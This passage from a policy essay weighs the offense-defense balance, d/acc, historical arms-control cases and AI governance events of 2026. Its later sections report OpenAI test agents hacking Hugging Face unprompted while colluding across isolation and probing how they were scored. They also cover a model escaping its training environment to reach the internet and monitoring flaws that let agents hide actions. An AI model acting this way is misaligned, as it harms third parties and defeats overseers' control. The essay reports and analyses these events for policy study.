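One of their illustrations is a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the shorter one. Similarly, when two armies are small, the defender leaves gaps along the front where the attacker can concentrate troops and break through. As both armies grow, the defender fills the gaps, and the attacker can't keep adding troops at one point because only so many can usefully fight there. At equal strength,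 the side behind cover has the advantage.

They apply the same reasoning to software flaws. An attacker benefits from finding a flaw only if the defender has missed it. When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so the attacker can use most of those he finds, but when both find nearly all the flaws, he can use almost none.

The following example uses invented numbers, which are not Garfinkel and Dafoe's. A program has 20 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw he finds before anyone can use it. The attacker can use a particular flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that he has at least one usable flaw is

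1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]^20

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number of usable flaws | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

A new tool that raises the share of flaws each side finds from 1% to 5% therefore makes the program much less safe, even though the defender has it too. If the tool keeps improving until both sides find 99%, the program is again as safe as it was at the start. Someone who measured the tool's effect early on might wrongly conclude that it would always favour attackers.

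The later advantage for defenders is fragile, however. It depends on several assumptions:

- **Fast repairs.** If both sides find 99% of the flaws but the defender fixes only 80% of his in time, the attacker's chance rises from 18% to 99%.
- **Equal resources.** If the attacker finds 99% and a poorer defender finds 90%, it is 88%.
- **A small number of flaws.** With 200 flaws instead of 20, it is 86% even when both sides find 99% and the defender fixes all of his.
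- **No new flaws.** If programmers add flaws as fast as the defender removes them, he may never get ahead.

If attackers and defenders use similar automated tools, as is realistic, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders by leaving fewer for attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought that automated searching would have an ambiguous effect in the short run, but they expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

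In other conflicts, defenders may never catch up. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each with an 80% chance of hitting it. On average, 4% of the missiles get through. That is four out of 100, or forty out of 1,000 even if the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. The ship could reverse this increase only by filling the air with interceptors so densely that no missile could pass, but the interceptors would probably get in one another's way first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that swarms of defensive drones could do better. They left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result does not establish whether attackers or defenders will gain from advances in biology.

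### Has the balance ever changed much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will greatly help attackers, because earlier technological revolutions didn't. He points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of the world's people killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to air strikes.

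He suggests that the balance is stable because most attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land he captures, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. So a technology that makes attacking easier also makes it harder for attackers to defend themselves.

Some readers replied that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance. Castles helped defenders until cannon could destroy them, and machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe added that a strong defence can make a war longer and therefore deadlier, so he would look at conquest instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is almost certain that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. Many conquerors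 needed only a brief advantage, and if the balance recovered afterwards, that didn't help the people they had destroyed.

O'Keefe also noticed that the deadliest wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 but happened several times a century after that. A reader offered another explanation, that modern wars involve more countries at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the people in what is now the United Kingdom but barely affected the world total.

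Tabarrok's explanation also fails for the biological attacker people fear most, someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen. Such a person has no territory to hold and may not care about surviving. If attackers usually hold back because they have something to defend, people with nothing to defend are more dangerous. The record for the most extreme weapons is also short. Only a few governments have ever been able to build the most destructive nuclear devices that physicists have imagined, and none had a practical use for them.

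Speed could matter even if attackers and defenders improve equally. Suppose attackers need a month to exploit a newly announced software flaw, and a hospital takes three days to install the fix. If AI cuts the month to an hour, the hospital will be open to attack for almost three days.

A LessWrong post, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, compares fears of a badly upset balance to the failed predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. The comparison is helpful where people have time to react, as oil producers did when prices rose. But one of Tabarrok's readers had already argued that the Mongols had an advantage for about sixty years, and that the harm people suffer before a balance returns may matter more than the balance itself.

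Scholars also disagree about how the balance affects war between states. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* agrees that a strong advantage for defenders is best, but argues that a moderate advantage for attackers can be worse for states than a strong one. In its model, wars are likely when attackers have a strong advantage, but they tend to be short and less costly. With a moderate advantage, states have to spend heavily on arms to deter attacks, and any wars they fight are large. d/acc might therefore have to move the balance a long way towards defence before states benefited.

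### What tests show about cyber attack and defence

Recent tests show that AI is getting better at cyber attacks very quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the latest models did better on AISI's cyber tasks than the earlier trend implied. In September, according to The Next Web, AISI reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack and the targets were off limits, so the figures reflect the models' inclination to attack as well as their ability.

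These tests measure only attack. A model that can find a way into a system can usually also help the system's owner fix the weakness, so a high score could mean better security if defenders use the model first. Developers restrict releases for this reason. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

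Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that it had fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic said the same month that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The two reports are consistent, because Mozilla has skilled engineers and can update its users' browsers over the internet, while many other programs depend on a few volunteers or run on machines that their owners rarely update. Neither report shows that successful attacks became less common.

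The invented example with 20 flaws shows why a defender's head start may not last. If the defender can find 95% of the flaws while the attacker still finds 5%, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw falls from 62% to about 5%. Once the attacker can also find 95%, that chance returns to 62%, unless the defender has used the head start to find most of the remaining flaws. Early access is therefore most useful for programs whose makers can repair them quickly and keep searching.

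### What tests show about biological attack and defence

AI models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could supply that skill. They randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use mid-2025 AI models and a group that had only the internet, and gave both a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series, a difference that was not statistically significant.

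Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the results of separate tasks, they estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The results are evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists. They are much weaker evidence about newer models, or about how much AI could help people with laboratory experience.

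On the defence side, Balvi, a fund that Buterin set up, has paid for work on air filters, rapid tests, vaccines, ultraviolet lamps and early detection of epidemics. Unlike vaccines, air filters and ultraviolet lamps can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that lamps producing far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%.

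It is less certain whether such lamps prevent many infections in ordinary life, since people also catch diseases in places without them. Shoubridge and colleagues tested a different kind of ultraviolet lamp in a 2025 trial in Australian aged-care homes. In their main comparison, the difference in respiratory infections was too small to rule out chance.

Several partial defences can work well together, though. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends because buildings have clean air and 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a test detects the virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others:

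1. Cleaner air halves this to 1.5.
2. If 60% of people take precautions that prevent 60% of the remaining infections they would cause, it falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.96.
3. Each case now leads to less than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks.

The same measures would fail against a disease that each infected person normally passes to six others, because each case would still lead to 1.92 more. An attacker could also release several diseases at once. One of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that if people could easily make new viruses, everyone might need hundreds of vaccines, and doubted that people could physically tolerate that many or would be willing to take them. Clean air doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to invest in it as well as in faster vaccines.

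### Can people recognise defensive technology in advance?

Funders can follow d/acc only if they can tell what a technology will mainly do before it exists. Buterin admits that the categories are imprecise and that a technology may play different roles at different times. He classes nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral. But a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also produce material for a bomb, so people may have to distinguish between uses of the same plant.

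The distinction between defensive and offensive technology is easiest to draw for things that can hardly hurt anyone, such as air filters, food stocks and software repairs. It is harder for knowledge such as virology, which can help both vaccine makers and weapon makers, and for programs that find software flaws, which work the same way for attackers and defenders. In such cases, who gets the results first and how quickly defenders can use them matter more than whether the research is labelled defensive.

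A purely protective device can also make war more likely. If a country could shoot down every missile fired at it, it could attack others without fear of retaliation. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Toby Ord makes a similar objection to asteroid deflection.

Most of Buterin's favourite projects are clearly defensive. Cleaner air and local food self-sufficiency, for example, cannot be used to attack anyone. The difficulty of sorting technologies into offensive and defensive is therefore a serious objection to applying d/acc to everything, but not to spending more on the clearest cases.

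d/acc also puts less weight than Bostrom did on delaying dangerous technologies. Buterin thinks that a general slowdown can't last, because whoever cheats will get ahead. Nielsen is more hopeful about giving up particular technologies, and points to asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Those cases are encouraging, but people already had evidence of the harm, and manufacturers could sell something else. Neither may be true of a new weapon or a more capable AI.

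### When the AI is the attacker

Buterin suggests that an AI trying to take over the world might hack people's computers, create a pandemic, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. He argues that better cyber, biological and information defences would make each of these harder, and would be useful against human attackers even if no AI ever attempted a takeover.

In an interview, Buterin argued that people can tolerate one field in which attack has the advantage, because strong defences in others can compensate. That may be true of a war between states that have to win on several fronts, but it is less convincing when the attacker needs only one success. Suppose an AI has three independent ways to gain control, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Blocking one of the three completely would reduce this only to 51%.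 Halving the chance of each would reduce it to 39%, so broad protection is better here than perfect protection in one field, though it may still leave a large risk.

O'Keefe gives another reason why history may be a poor guide. People depend on air, food and healthy bodies, and a machine may not. A government that poisoned the world would poison its own citizens, but an AI that no longer needed human workers might have little to fear from its own weapon. The AI would then lack the reason for restraint that Tabarrok thinks kept past conflicts in balance.

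Information defence may be the weakest of the three. Developers can train an AI to persuade people by checking whether those people changed their minds. Training one to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because someone first has to decide which changes of mind were reasonable. Community Notes can help with a false claim about a public event, but not when an AI gradually wins a person's trust in private conversation.

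Defenders will also probably use AI to search for software flaws, design vaccines and detect false information. If the AI they rely on has dangerous aims, it could leave a flaw open or conceal a warning. Buterin wants protection that does not depend on "good AIs" being in charge, and some of his examples meet that standard. An air filter works regardless of an AI's aims, and a city with its own food and power can survive for a while without the internet.

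His long-term plan is for developers to build AI as a tool first, then connect it ever more closely to human brains, until any superintelligence is partly human. This would take surgery or sensors far better than today's, and probably decades of work. If superintelligence arrives in a few years, the hardware pause is the part of his programme most likely to help, but the chips would have to be installed before anyone knew they were needed.

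## Case evidence on institutions: markets, treaties, regulators and AI companies

Buterin's hardware pause would let three international bodies stop most of the world's advanced AI. Whether this would make people safer depends on who controls the pause, and the camps expect very different things from companies, regulators and treaties. The history of ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and nuclear power offers evidence on some of these expectations, as do the decisions companies and governments made about AI in 2026.

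### Who should hold the brake

Accelerationists trust competition to correct mistakes, because a company that makes a bad product loses customers to its rivals, while an official who makes a bad rule usually stays in office and the rule stays in force. They also expect large companies to turn regulation to their own advantage. In "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists who supported Prohibition on principle and the bootleggers who supported it because it made them rich. He thinks people who sincerely fear AI resemble the Baptists, while the heads of some AI companies resemble the bootleggers and hope for rules that will keep out competitors.

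Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world is far stronger policing and global governance, which would give public authorities the power to restrain dangerous technology. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for signs of forbidden work.

Buterin considers such concentrated power a catastrophic risk in itself. A permanent world tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so he and Bostrom disagree about which existential risk is greater.

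The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs an emergency brake. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They oppose treating AI models like plutonium, which only a few trusted parties may hold. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Many people know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling. Governments that wanted to restrict access would need ever more intrusive controls.
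2. If only a few companies could offer such models, everyone would depend on them, and one failure could affect everybody.
3. Restrictions would also keep good tools from defenders.
4. Governments should therefore protect the likely targets. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, and most of it would be useful even to someone who fears AI much more than they do. But resilience means absorbing harm and recovering from it, so it isn't enough for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. They can recommend it with confidence because they think AI is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe.

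Post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth, think all these proposals overlook the cause. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an economy built for endless growth rewards AI companies for speed and profit, which conflict with safety. They criticise effective accelerationists above all for trusting free markets to guide the technology. They would treat AI as a shared resource, favour tools that people control rather than agents that act alone, and cap the use of natural resources.

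The caps are meant to counter the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of keeping the savings. Similarly, a company that halved the danger of its AI might then use the AI twice as much. O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing when they say that developers in a growth economy would be training AI to pursue growth, since a company can want growth without training its AI to pursue it.

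### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs, and they later agreed to stop using them almost entirely. Every country has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. A UN scientific panel expects the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

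The Montreal Protocol gave countries incentives to join. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and rich members paid for poorer ones to replace their equipment. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation but supported an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The treaty also survived some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

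The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments can cooperate to control a profitable technology. They restricted CFCs without monitoring individuals or creating a world government, which fits Buterin's view better than Bostrom's. Accelerationists can fairly reply that the new chemicals companies developed made the treaty inexpensive to comply with. But manufacturers would have had little reason to switch if governments hadn't acted, because CFCs worked well and the damage fell on everyone.

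### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without the bomb promised not to get it, and five that had it promised to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert uranium and plutonium from civilian reactors to weapons.

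Inspectors can count bomb material because it is scarce and hard to make. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

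Bostrom can cite this record as evidence that international control can slow the spread of a very dangerous technology for half a century. Buterin can reply that the treaty left five governments with weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Both are right, but the treaty may not deserve all the credit for the slow spread. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied instead on an American promise to defend them, and others may never have wanted a bomb.

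### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids members to develop, make or keep such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the 1970s, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people. The wider programme produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the deception only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

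A promise that nobody can check is thus a poor defence against a government determined to break it. The case also counts against restraint by one side alone, since the Soviet Union did not follow the American example. But most members probably never wanted these weapons, and the ban may have helped to keep it that way, so the case doesn't show that the ban was useless. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the body responsible for the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's, so governments have hardly tested what a well-funded version could do.

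Post-growth economists have difficulty with this case too. Biopreparat had no shareholders and the Soviet economy was not a free market, yet fear of a rival was enough to make the state build one of the most dangerous weapons programmes in history. Ending the pursuit of growth would remove the commercial pressure to hurry, but it would not remove that fear.

### Nuclear power

Optimists' favourite example of harm from slowing a technology is nuclear power. By Our World in Data's estimates, coal kills roughly 800 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, even counting deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, American regulators tightened their rules, and companies cancelled dozens of planned reactors. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, coal replaced much of the lost power. The economists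 Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year.

This is strong evidence that caution can cause deaths and that people notice a rare accident more readily than steady deaths from smoke, but weaker evidence that regulators alone stopped nuclear power. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from factors such as labour supervision rather than reactor hardware. Some of that supervision was a response to safety rules, but some was poor management. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than companies had expected. A strong state doesn't always bring stagnation either, since France built dozens of reactors in the same era with a state-owned company and a standard design.

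An accident at a nuclear power station can't end civilisation, so a regulator who demands too much proof of safety from reactors makes people worse off without protecting them from a catastrophe on that scale. The same strictness might be sensible for a technology with even a small chance of causing extinction. People who cite nuclear power against AI regulation therefore have to argue that AI's risks are more like those of a power station than those of nuclear weapons.

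### Famous cases and missing comparisons

Writers keep citing these four cases because each illustrates someone's argument well. They leave out the treaties that changed little and the regulators who did a reasonable job without attracting attention. The four cases are therefore not a representative sample, and counting how many support each camp would be a mistake.

Nobody can observe the same world without the rule either, so the best substitute is a simulation. In 2009 NASA scientists modelled a world in which countries had kept increasing their use of CFCs by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. But people in that world would surely have noticed the damage and acted, so the comparison exaggerates what the Montreal Protocol achieved. No simulation of this quality exists for nuclear weapons, so we have only Kennedy's guess.

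### A dropped pledge and a break-in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

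A company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, much as American restraint on biological weapons did not restrain the Soviet Union. But the change also meant that the company had kept its pledge only until doing so might become expensive. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government to make safety testing compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance, which is Andreessen's bootlegger argument.

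Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to attack it. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test would be scored. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small, but OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

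On 18 August OpenAI announced a slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

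On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules require companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and, ultimately, order it to withdraw a model from the European market. A week before these powers began, however, a law took effect that postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

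### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind partly because, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up progress by helping to build its successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

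Amodei thought that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators could check whether companies keep their word, which nobody can do for the parties to the biological weapons treaty. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

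Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. According to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns", he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and noted that Meta had already delayed one of its own models. His position fairly represents the argument for letting each company decide when to slow down.

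Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that the United States should develop AI ["as fast as we can"](#). He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, noted that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero a few weeks after saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since he still thought that laboratories could stop without waiting for the government. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so it would lose business in a long slowdown.

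President Trump responded on 14 September in a phone call with Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, says Huang held a microphone to his phone so that the audience could hear. Trump said that robots would not take over the world and that a slowdown could help China. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which also criticised the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

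Each government had thus refused to slow down partly because of the other. This is the coordination problem that Bostrom describes. Most of the leading companies agreed with Amodei, but their agreement did little to solve it.

### A voluntary accord and a hotline

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access from a training environment. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the repaired environment, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

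Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

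The promises currently have no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government has appointed no auditor and that there is no agreed testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". On 3 December, more than two months after signing, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

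In late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A warning channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

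### How long is a useful delay?

On 18 November OpenAI said it was still holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

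Twelve days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes people can build AI safely. But he no longer wanted to rely on companies' promises. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to companies with the most advanced models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or even internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

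Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January and adopted a waiting period of its own, of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that AI which improves itself might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. The most delay that different waiting periods could add would then be:

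- **14 days each:** 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months.
- **60 days each:** 360 days, or about a year.
- **90 days each:** 540 days, or about a year and a half.

The proposed law could therefore produce roughly the extra year or two that Amodei asked for, but Anthropic's own rule could not. The real delay would be shorter in every case, because researchers could keep working with the older models while they waited. Anthropic presumably chose the shorter period for the same reason it had in February, that a company slowing down alone falls behind its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

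The table compares the three arrangements for controlling the most advanced models.

| Arrangement | Who checks the company | Who can stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | The company | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU market | In force |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | A regulator | A proposal |

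Critics attacked the proposal from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but said nothing about how to make the regulator trustworthy, Freedom Bunker reports. Le Pogam also expected the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Exempting smaller companies only partly answers this, because a newcomer would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious rival. On the other side, Congressman Greg Casar said that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

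In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked most of the principles but doubted they would be effective, since a company could write a risk report to satisfy the law and keep its real thinking elsewhere. He also found that evaluators inside the companies were not getting the full access they had been promised, because the companies were protecting trade secrets. This is a serious weakness because the plan relies on outsiders to verify everything else.

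### Voluntary correction, or correction after harm?

The events of 2026 offer a good case for trusting companies to correct themselves. OpenAI stopped some of its training within five weeks of an incident that hurt nobody, whereas governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning to agree on the Montreal Protocol. OpenAI also published what had gone wrong and withheld a product it could have sold. Its main rival agreed to give outsiders access. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model, so at least one company slowed down before anything forced it to. No American law required any of this, and officials drafting one in July might have written rules for the wrong danger. People acted on the warning that small failures gave them, which is how Jason Crawford thinks people learn to be safe.

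The opposite reading is also strong. Five months before the break-in, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though keeping it might have mattered. OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after the victim went public. It slowed down, released Astra, and had another escape within three weeks. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the agents had been able to do lasting damage, a correction five weeks later would have helped very little.

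Both readings fit the events because the harm happened to be small. The first assumes that later failures will also be small enough to learn from, while the second assumes that one of them may not be. Post-growth economists can also cite the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), which noted that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Anthropic had also released two new frontier models that month.

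If a company chose to stop at its own expense when nothing had gone wrong, that would be better evidence in the companies' favor than any repair after an incident. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The six companies have also promised to hire auditors, which could provide another test if an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that is ready to sell.

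## Forecasts, expert surveys and the estimates built on them

People can learn from small failures only if a catastrophic one doesn't come first, and nobody can tell from history how likely that is with machines and pathogens that don't exist yet. Some researchers therefore ask specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate the probability. The answers range from well below 1% to about 50%, depending heavily on who answers and exactly what they are asked.

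### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He thought AI was the largest risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He put all natural risks together at one in 10,000, so in his view nearly all the risk comes from human activity.

These figures are Ord's own judgements after studying each risk, not the output of a model, and he warned that the true values could easily be three times higher or lower. He also allowed for people recognising the dangers and responding. His figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that everyone would carry on as before.

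### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Roughly half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, where most questions were about the next year or two.

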